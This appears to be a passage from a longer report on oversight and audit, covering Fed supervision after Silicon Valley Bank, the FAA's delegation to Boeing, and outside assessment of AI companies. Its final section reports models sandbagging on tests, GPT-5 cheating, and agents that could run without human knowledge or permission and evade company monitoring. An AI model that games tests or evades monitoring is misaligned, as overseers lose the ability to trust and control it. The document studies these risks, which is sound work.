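### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent group's assets roughly tripled in two years, to $211 billion at the end of 2021, and the bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because investors could buy new ones that paid more. By the end of the year, the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, and its shareholders' equity was only about $16 billion. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit and therefore uninsured. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

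The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure of Silicon Valley Bank "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank". It said that the executives had failed to manage basic risks and that the board had failed to hold them accountable. It also said that the Fed's own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

In November 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) supervisors issued six findings about how it managed liquidity, including its stress tests and its plan for emergency funding. In May 2022, they issued three urgent findings about board oversight, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered the bank's governance rating and began to draft an informal enforcement agreement, which they had still not delivered when the bank failed. Meanwhile, SVB changed an assumption in its interest-rate model, which made its risk look smaller, instead of reducing the risk.

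Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, partly blamed the Fed itself for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, concluding that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision by reducing standards" (quoted in bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*).

His successor, Michelle Bowman, disagrees. In March 2026 she announced an outside review by Starling, a consulting firm, saying that Fed staff had carried out the first one quickly and with a limited scope. According to *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs, the preliminary findings were that supervisors had identified SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, or should have. The review found that they did not act because of a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought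 it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and because it was unclear who had the authority to decide. It also found that neither the loosening of bank regulation in 2018 nor any directive from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had caused the delay.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had already questioned Starling's connections to Quarles, replied that the review appeared to "rewrite history". In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Fed's inspector general was asked to consider whether a fourth government review was a waste of money. The Fed had not released the full report when Bowman presented the findings in September 2026. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the first instalment as mainly an assessment of the three earlier reviews, so the new review has added little independent evidence so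 far.

In an October speech, Bowman said that SVB had received 54 findings from 2019 until it failed, and that none addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This is hard to reconcile with the six liquidity findings of 2021, unless she meant that they concerned SVB's tests and plans rather than its dependence on uninsured depositors. A flawed stress test is a procedural weakness, but it can also keep managers from seeing a run coming.

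The two accounts agree that the examiners knew a good deal and acted too slowly. Barr attributes the delay mainly to pressure on examiners to be less assertive, and Bowman to unclear authority and too many minor findings. Both causes could have contributed. An examiner who expects to need a conclusive case will spend months gathering evidence, especially if several committees have to approve the case.

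### The charge that examiners had begun to manage banks

Bankers had complained for years that examiners interfered too much. After 2008, supervisors had placed so many expectations on boards that directors spent much of their time on details that executives could have handled. The Fed's February 2021 guidance on boards of domestic holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets tried to separate directors' work from executives' work. Under the guidance, executives run the business, while the board sets the strategy and the amount of risk the company will accept, holds executives to account, and protects the independence of risk managers and internal auditors.

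The guidance corrected a side effect of the Fed's own supervision. It separated the role of directors from that of executives, but it did not separate examiners from either group. Examiners could still judge whether a board was effective, as they did at SVB a year later.

Critics also complain more broadly that a matter requiring attention has the effect of an order without the safeguards of one. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes such findings as informal communications that "often operate as de facto mandates". A company can comment on a draft public rule and sue over the final text, whereas a bank that appeals an examiner's finding risks annoying the people who will rate its management. If the examiners prefer a particular committee structure, adopting it may be the only safe response, even though the finding does not require it.

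Banks and their supporters also objected to the subjects of the findings. One told the OCC and the FDIC that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks and that employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. Another argued that supervisors had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private dealings with individual banks.

It is hard to judge how common this was, because the findings are confidential and most of the testimony comes from banks. Segarra's recordings suggest the opposite fault, at least at Goldman. Both faults can exist together, since examiners may demand better documents because that is easy to do, and avoid challenging a profitable deal because the bank will fight back.

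### Confining findings to financial harm

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit findings based on imprudent practice to cases involving material financial harm. They received 36 comments and issued the final rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026), in August 2026, effective 2 November. The rule creates three levels.

| Level | Test | Consequence for the bank |
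|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent, and likely to cause material financial harm if it continues, or has already done so | Possible formal enforcement, including orders to stop |
| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent, and could reasonably be expected to cause such harm in foreseeable conditions, or has already done so; or an actual violation of banking law | The bank must correct the problem and report to its board |
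| Supervisory observation | A weakness below that standard | No plan required |

For the first two levels, a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts. The agencies define harm to a bank's financial condition as losses or other damage to its capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, which are the CAMELS components other than management. Examiners can still criticise bad management under the new test, but to require a correction they must connect it to the bank's finances or show that the bank broke the law.

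The connection need not be direct. The agencies give the example of outdated operating systems, which could cause material losses because criminals often exploit them to shut a company down. The agencies refused to define "material" or "likely" with a number, because a percentage would give a false sense of precision. Examiners must rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning", so they still have considerable discretion. The threshold for material harm is also proportionally lower at a large, complex bank than at a small one.

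The agencies want to give boards and managers more room to act on "their business judgment and risk tolerance". This aim is sensible where shareholders bear the loss, but less convincing where the insurance fund does. The agencies partly recognise this by treating a material risk to the fund as enough to justify a finding.

The Fed made similar changes through instructions to its staff. Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told examiners not to be distracted by processes and documents that posed no material risk, and not to give the management rating more weight than the others. The Fed published the memorandum, dated 29 October, on 18 November. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced it in April. Examiners may now issue a safety finding only if a deficiency would create "a significant probability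 of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or has already caused such harm.

The Fed also changed who checks that a bank has corrected a problem. Under both versions, examiners should normally rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm the correction, and should close the finding without first testing whether the correction lasts. If the problem returns, they can issue a new finding. This saves work at a bank with good auditors, but at SVB internal audit was the subject of an urgent finding. The principles let examiners do their own checks where they have judged the auditors ineffective, but this exception does not cover weak auditors whom examiners have not yet identified.

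The April version also introduced a better reason for banks to look for their own deficiencies. A bank that identifies one and promptly begins a reasonable repair will normally receive only an observation. Coglianese and Lazer had shown how a firm may avoid studying its own risks if the regulator will force it to act on the results. The new policy reduces this disincentive, although a bank might also announce a problem shortly before the examiners find it.

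### The opponents' reply

Opponents of the OCC and FDIC rule argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, and that examiners who wait until harm is likely will often act too late. They also pointed out that a bank can face a small chance of a catastrophic loss that is never "likely", and that managers might improve short-term results by cutting controls.

The agencies replied that the commenters had not demonstrated a link between poor procedures and later losses, and that the claim did not match their own supervisory experience. They gave no figures for that experience either. Some broader evidence favours the opponents. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared banks that were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district, and so received more attention from supervisors, with similar banks elsewhere.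 The closely supervised banks held safer loans and had less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Because the study measures the amount of attention, it cannot show whether supervisors' findings about governance contributed to these outcomes.

The agencies have a better answer to the danger of acting too late. A matter requiring attention needs only a reasonable expectation of harm in foreseeable conditions, which is a lower standard than "likely". The agencies believe this standard could have dealt with SVB, because examiners in 2022 could reasonably have foreseen a steep rise in interest rates. They also name inadequate plans for emergency funding as a possible risk to the insurance fund, so examiners could probably still have issued some of the liquidity findings of 2021. The urgent finding about the board would have been harder to justify. The bank had just reported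 record profits, and examiners would have had to explain how weak oversight could be expected to cause a material loss.

Governor Barr cautioned against narrowing oversight when the Fed published its new supervisory principles (Orrick, *Fed issues new supervisory principles as Fed Governor Barr cautions against narrowing*, 2025). Bowman said in a Federal Reserve statement (2025) that the new approach "is not about narrowing our focus—it is about sharpening it". She will have a good case if examiners use the time they save to force early decisions about large risks. In October 2026 she announced that five regional leaders would take charge of supervision and that the Fed would rely less on committees, which she said had provided "plausible deniability" (Reuters, in The Standard, *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*). This change in responsibility addresses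 the delay at SVB more directly than a higher threshold for findings does.

The OCC and the FDIC would normally need another public rulemaking to reverse their changes. The Fed can change its principles more easily because they are only guidance, and it issued a further version on 24 September 2026. State supervisors had asked the OCC and the FDIC to wait for the Fed, warning of inconsistent results, but the two agencies went ahead. New York's regulator, which supervises some of the largest banks, has announced no change to its own practice, according to Crowell & Moring. A state examiner may therefore issue a formal finding where a federal examiner would record an observation.

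Banks may still feel some pressure to act on observations, despite the rule. An OCC examiner cannot turn an observation into a matter requiring attention merely because the bank did nothing about it, but can use the same information when rating the bank's management. Crowell & Moring advises its clients to keep tracking observations and to record why they accepted or declined each one.

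## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, 2018 to 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, delegates much of its checking to employees of the companies it regulates. At Boeing, more than 1,000 people approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays these employees and controls their careers. An auditor, by contrast, may not act as a client's employee, even temporarily.

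Congress first allowed such delegation in the 1920s, and Boeing received its current form of authority in 2009. The employees who use this authority, called unit members, are legally distinct from Boeing while they do the FAA's work and must act independently of the company.

Suppose Boeing's engineers redesign a bracket that holds an overhead bin. They calculate the loads, test the bracket and write a report showing that it meets FAA rules. A unit member, who may sit a few desks away, reviews the report and approves the design for the FAA. FAA staff supervise the unit and audit some of its work, but they may never look at this bracket. If the unit member asks for another test, the delay costs Boeing money, and her supervisor at Boeing may later help decide her pay.

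The main reason for delegation is scale. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to the View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. The people who design aircraft also tend to understand them best. But delegation makes the FAA depend on assessors who have something to lose by annoying the company.

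### Two crashes and the pressure on unit members

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. A 2020 House of Representatives committee report on the crashes cited a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, during the MAX's certification. Of the employees who replied and had authority delegated by the FAA, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

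This pressure explains only part of what went wrong. Boeing has admitted that its employees deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). The group's members worked for the FAA, but they depended on what the company told them, as the NRC had before the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and they based their decision on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS.

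Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act defines interference with unit members to include threats, harassment, and company duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's management from its design engineers.

The FAA had already taken back one delegated task. In 2019, its own inspectors took over issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX (Fortune, 2025). They did the same for the larger 787 in 2022, after production defects. Boeing kept the rest of its delegated authority.

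### The expert panel

The 2020 Act also required an expert review of companies with delegated authority over large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel had 24 members: two from NASA, five FAA employees, six union representatives, eight people from airlines and other manufacturers, two independent engineers and a lawyer. It was well informed but not fully independent, because one of the FAA employees managed the office that oversaw Boeing and two of the unions represented Boeing workers.

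From March 2023 to February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and the two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel observed a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Boeing described safety as the company's foundation in its policy, but many employees did not know about its safety culture programme or what it was for. Employees doubted that the official reporting system, Speak Up, was anonymous, and preferred to report problems to their managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these reports systematically. Managers might also have to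 investigate reports from within their own chain of command.

Product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. Boeing counted how many employees had completed its safety training but did not measure whether they could apply it.

The reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation against unit members, but managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Some unit members noticed that their managers behaved differently or gave them different work after they raised concerns about interference. Some engineers in the unit still answered to their old supervisors after the reorganisation. An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over the engineer's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.

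The panel also criticised the FAA. It heard that FAA managers had overruled the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members by reaching agreements with Boeing without consulting either group. In these cases the unit members had evidently taken a stricter position than the FAA managers.

The panel's evidence has limits. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The report mostly attributes views to "many" or "some" employees without giving numbers. It also does not compare Boeing with another manufacturer, so it cannot show whether Boeing's culture was unusually weak. Its findings about practices, such as who audits the engineers, are firmer because they are easier to check.

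### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place.

The expert panel's report came out seven weeks after the accident, too late for Boeing and the FAA to act on it beforehand. But most of its evidence was older. The interviews took 11 weeks, and the FAA (2024) announced on 24 January that the panel had interviewed more than 250 people, so most of the interviews must have taken place before the plug failed. The panel had found signs of a weak culture without knowing about this accident, although it knew about the two crashes. It was not looking for missing bolts, and earlier publication might not have made any difference.

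An older case shows more clearly that detecting a problem is not enough, even when the regulator obtains the right promise. In 2015, three years before the first crash, Boeing settled several FAA enforcement cases, partly by promising to introduce a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards, throughout its airliner business. The FAA did not accept the system until 2020, after both crashes, and in February 2024 it was still telling Boeing to develop the system further.

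The accident also casts doubt on whether the FAA could solve the problem simply by taking back delegated work. FAA inspectors had been issuing the final certificate for every new MAX since 2019, but by that stage the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been. Replacing a company inspector with a government one at the end of the production line does little to catch a mistake that later assembly work has already hidden.

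### Boeing's plan and the production cap

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the day after the door plug failed. It then audited Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems for six weeks and found multiple apparent breaches of quality control requirements, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). At Boeing, these included problems with manufacturing process control and with the handling and storage of parts.

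In late February the agency's head, Michael Whitaker, gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan that dealt with both the audit and the expert panel's report. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA later said it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Of these, 44 were addressed to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both.

Boeing delivered its plan on 30 May. It promised more training, closer oversight of suppliers and simpler instructions, and said it would ensure that workers completed and approved each stage of production before an aircraft moved on. Boeing also had to identify performance measures, with limits that would trigger corrective action. One measure was employee proficiency, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FAA will not allow Boeing to boost 737 MAX production yet*. Senior FAA officials reviewed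 the measures with Boeing every week. In *Implementation of Boeing's Comprehensive Action Plan*, Whitaker (2024) told Congress that the agency had worked closely with Boeing while it wrote the plan, which gave the FAA a stake in the plan's success.

The FAA had imposed its strongest measure in January, when it refused to let Boeing raise MAX production above 38 aircraft a month until it was satisfied that the company had resolved its quality problems.

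Like Wells Fargo under the Fed's limit on its growth, Boeing kept control over its hiring, training and management. But the production cap changed the financial value of these decisions. At 47 aircraft a month, Boeing would build 108 more a year than at 38. A manager who wanted money for training could now argue that better quality would allow the company to build more aircraft, whereas without a cap they might have had to argue for slowing down.

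Boeing also had to plan its factories around quality standards. It had hoped to build 57 MAX aircraft a month at its plant in Renton, Washington. Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in August 2024, said in May 2026 that the plant could not reach that rate "with our current safety and quality processes", according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. He gave this as a reason for adding a production line in Everett, which Boeing had been preparing since 2023.

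It is hard to tell how much the cap improved quality. For most of 2024 Boeing was building fewer than 38 aircraft a month anyway, partly because of a strike. In 2025 Ortberg said that production defects on the MAX had fallen by 30 percent since the previous year, according to American Machinist's *FAA Keeping Cap on 737 MAX Rate*. The figure comes from the company, and extra inspections or slower work could explain the drop just as well as the cap.

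In October 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 of its 737 Max jets a month, and in May 2026 it supported an increase to 47. AviationPros says the FAA lifted its formal cap in October 2025, but The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output as still capped at 42 in May 2026. Either way, Boeing completed an FAA review before moving to 47. Slow wing production then made that rate harder to sustain, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX at 47*, so by September 2026 Boeing's own factories were limiting output more than the FAA was.

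### The return of delegated certificates

From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA said that the two sets of inspections had produced comparable results. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that on 20 July 2026 the agency let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all new aircraft of both types. The FAA still inspects the production lines and audits Boeing's work, and Boeing cannot approve the designs of the new MAX 7 and MAX 10 by itself. In 2025, the FAA also extended Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years.

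Alternating the inspections was a sensible test. View from the Wing reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found FAA officials had no objective criteria when they tried to return the authority in 2023. But during the trial Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare their results with its own. Similar results also do not show that either team would have noticed missing bolts behind a cabin wall. Unannounced repeat inspections, like those of the factories in Gujarat, would better test whether Boeing's inspectors remain as strict now that the trial is over.

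### A compliance consultant instead of a monitor

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over the deception about MCAS, but agreed to defer prosecution. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to create an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal that December. The non-prosecution agreement of May 2025 dropped the guilty plea and the monitor, and required Boeing to hire a compliance consultant.

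Boeing proposes the consultant, and the department approves or rejects the choice based only on the candidate's expertise and independence from Boeing. The consultant helps Boeing assess its anti-fraud programme, recommends changes and sends the department at least two reports. Boeing can refuse any recommendation but must explain why to the department.

The main difference from a monitor is that the consultant both helps Boeing with its reviews and reports to the government on them, which creates a self-review threat. The consultant's lack of formal power is a smaller difference, because a company with a monitor can also decline recommendations. The agreement includes some safeguards. The consultant must report a suspected crime directly to the department and may not work for Boeing for two years after the agreement ends.

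The consultant may not review Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions, because these remain the FAA's responsibility. This prevents two overseers from giving Boeing conflicting advice, but it makes the consultant's job awkward. One of the department's complaints was that Boeing had failed to connect its compliance programme with its safety and quality programmes, and the consultant must assess that connection without judging the engineering decisions involved.

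The department was more directive about money, requiring Boeing to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, although Boeing can choose the projects. This requirement comes closer to managing the company than anything the consultant can do.

The Seattle Times (2026) noted that the agreement gave Boeing more influence over who would oversee its compliance. Some of the victims' families challenged the whole agreement under the Crime Victims' Rights Act. They argued the department had not properly consulted them and had misled them about how final the deal was. In principle, prosecutors could refile the charge, but the families said the legal deadline for doing so had passed.

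On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled that the department had not violated the families' rights in making the agreement. It also held that the Act did not let it review the substance of the lower court's decision to dismiss the case. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complained that the court had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. The families asked the full court to review the ruling, and Boeing and the government opposed that request, according to *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA* (Chiem, 2026).

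The agreement requires Boeing's directors to meet the families, if the families wish, to discuss the company's conduct and its safety programmes. The families have no part in choosing the consultant and no right to read the consultant's reports.

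## From testing AI models to examining AI companies, 2023 to August 2026

Outside assessors of advanced AI began by testing finished models. These tests measure how well a model does tasks that would be dangerous if it could do them reliably, such as breaking into a computer network. METR, an American nonprofit, published tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. Government institutes in Britain and the United States later tested models before release and found faults that the developers corrected.

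Almost all the entries in METR's *Featured Research* from before autumn 2025 are tests of individual models. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In March 2026, it tested how well Anthropic monitored the AI agents working inside the company, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

### Risks that a test of the finished model can miss

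Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Internal versions may have fewer safeguards than the public product and more access to the company's computers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an auditor can be right about a company's best-known product and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

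A model's safety also depends on how the company runs it. A model that can write working attack software may do little harm if the company filters its answers and watches for misuse. It becomes more dangerous if an engineer loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Companies make such changes constantly, so Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

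Even assessors who tested only models depended on what companies told them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading. If those answers had been wrong, METR could have run every test properly and still reached the wrong conclusion, much as inaccurate information from the owner of Davis-Besse misled the NRC.

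Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. A model might deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. METR used an AI system to read GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that sandbagging was unlikely, though it caught the model cheating many times. Developers often hide this reasoning from ordinary users, so an assessor needs the company's cooperation to read it in full.

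### Grading companies from public evidence

An assessor that relies mainly on what companies publish doesn't have to ask their permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes this approach. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, collected public material on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

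| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a model's deployment without needing top executives to agree.

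The comment about Meta is the most useful of these because it compares a written policy with the company's conduct. The comment about xAI is harder to interpret because the index gives the same grade to a company with no safety team and a company that has one but publishes nothing about it. This encourages companies to publish more, but a company can also raise its grade by writing better documents. Companies' own answers to the questionnaire fill some of the gaps.

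The institute observes and states findings but cannot demand information, so it can be blunt. Its reviewers advised OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. This advice concerns who should hold power inside the company, and OpenAI can ignore it.

### Checking a company against its own safety framework

In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The paper proposes a narrower kind of assessment, in which an outside reviewer checks whether a company is doing what it promised in its safety framework. It covers who should carry out the review, what information they should use, how they should judge compliance, what they should publish, how their findings should affect development and when the review should take place. For each question it offers a minimalist,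 a more ambitious and a comprehensive option.

In the earlier invented case, a compliance reviewer could use the alert queue to establish that the company had broken its 24-hour promise, without needing a theory of safety culture. If the company had promised nothing about alerts, the same delay would not be a breach, however few people were on the team. Such a review considers staffing and culture only when they explain a broken promise or when the company has made a promise about them.

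The company also writes the standard and can change it, so it can avoid breaking a pledge by withdrawing it first. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have built a durable alternative. British nuclear sites also write their own staffing baselines, but their regulator can challenge the reasoning and does not have to accept a lower number.

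Vague thresholds cause a different problem, because two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a company has reached one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

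The Centre acknowledges in its proposal that reviews can cost money, expose secrets and damage a company's reputation. Better procedures can reduce the first two problems, but the fear of a damaged reputation is also one of the main reasons a company would take the review seriously.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit that covers the company's models, computing hardware and governance. Governance here means how the company decides to develop and release models, responds to incidents and assigns responsibility, as well as its safety culture. They argue that auditors need to understand governance to know how far to trust everything else they examine. For example, a test report is less reliable if its writer was under pressure to approve a launch.

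The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level does not mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor. The cost estimates in the table are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors learn about the organisation | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Its organisation chart, key staff and written statements, with a few interviews about reporting lines | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
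| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Records of decisions, incidents and the use of computing power; interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any process or decision, including internal messages about safety; major decisions as managers make them | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
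| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, checked by several independent teams with unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new methods of evasion |

If auditors visited the company with four empty posts, at AAL-1 they would probably see 12 posts on an organisation chart and ask the head of the team who reports to whom. At AAL-2 they would interview the eight reviewers and read the records of the managers' decision to start the training run. At AAL-3 they could follow that decision as managers made it and see the team's messages asking for more people.

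None of this access lets the auditors give orders, so even at AAL-4 they remain at step 3 on the scale of intervention. But observing decisions as managers make them creates a mild self-review threat. An auditor who watches managers start a risky training run and raises no objection will find it awkward to criticise the decision a year later. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to spread good practices from one company to another, so an auditor may later have to judge a practice it recommended.

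They expect culture to change slowly, so they suggest assessing culture and governance in depth once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. If interviews reveal a habit of cutting corners in one part of the company, auditors should look for technical faults there. Auditors can use findings about culture in this way without having to score it.

In January 2026 the researchers considered only AAL-1 achievable. They hoped AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. Auditors also still lack agreed standards for judging a company. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI systems and so have an interest in the demand for audits.

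The proposal would remove the company's control over payment only at the higher levels, with AAL-3 requiring that the money come from someone else. At AAL-2, the auditor only needs enough income from other sources and a cooling-off period before its staff can move to the company. Gujarat's pollution auditors misreported measurements much simpler than anything in an AAL-1 audit, which suggests that who pays the auditor matters even at the lower levels.

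### The industry's position on corporate governance

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives outside assessment a smaller role. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes and corporate governance. The Forum's reason is that internal teams know their own systems best.

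Under the Forum's approach, an outsider can confirm the company's own tests, try different tests, or supply expertise the company lacks. To confirm a safety claim, the outsider may examine how the company reasons from test results to a decision about release. The company generally decides when to bring in an outsider and how deep the assessment should go. An outsider who designs a specialised test for the company and later assesses it creates a self-review threat, the risk that comes from judging one's own work.

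Brundage and colleagues agree that audits do not replace internal safety work, but disagree about who should choose what the auditor examines. In their view, developers have a conflict of interest because they want to release models quickly but must also decide whether those models are too dangerous to release. Safety teams may be pressured to narrow their tests or approve a launch early, and a close-knit group may stop questioning its own assumptions. They therefore argue that auditors should choose their own criteria, follow up unexpected problems and examine the company's governance.

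The company's greater knowledge, which the Forum points to, is a good reason to let it choose the remedy but a poor reason to let it set the limits of the inquiry. Financial auditors also know less about a business than its managers do, yet they decide which controls to test. A business that does not cooperate with them risks losing its audit opinion. AI developers were under no comparable pressure when the Forum wrote its report, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union were beginning to impose safety duties on them.

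### METR's assessment of four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the companies themselves, whether or not they were about to release a model.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The company also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

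METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started such an operation on a small scale, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

METR had most of the editorial control, meaning the power to decide what a report says and whether to publish it. No company could veto the public report. Each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. But a company could leave the project without explanation at any point before it approved its disclosures, and the company with the most to hide would have had the best reason to do so.

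METR is unusually frank about how its relationships with companies affected its work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, only free use of models, so it lacks the Gujarat auditors' financial motive, but it still needs each company's consent for the next assessment.

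As a result, the Future of Life Institute ranks companies publicly with little inside information, while METR, which has much more, publishes no ranking. A company that performed badly in METR's assessment would face little pressure from customers or rivals, because they could not identify it.

The report is also of limited use for assessing management. A company's monitoring of its agents depends partly on staffing, since someone has to deal with the alerts. But METR organised its evidence around what the agents might do and did not set out to judge whether managers listened to their safety staff.

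### Evidence about staffing and culture

An assessor judging staffing and culture at an AI company could ask for evidence on safety jobs, computing power, delayed or stopped work, staff surveys and internal warnings. METR came closest to obtaining some of this evidence at Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR received data on training and computing power and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also used informal staff polls.

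| Evidence | What an assessor could learn | What outsiders are known to have obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Filled and vacant safety posts | Whether the company has the people to do what it promises | A judgement by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers about xAI, without a published count of posts |
| Safety's share of computing power | Whether safety researchers can run the experiments they need | Computing data from Anthropic, which METR used to study the pace of AI progress |
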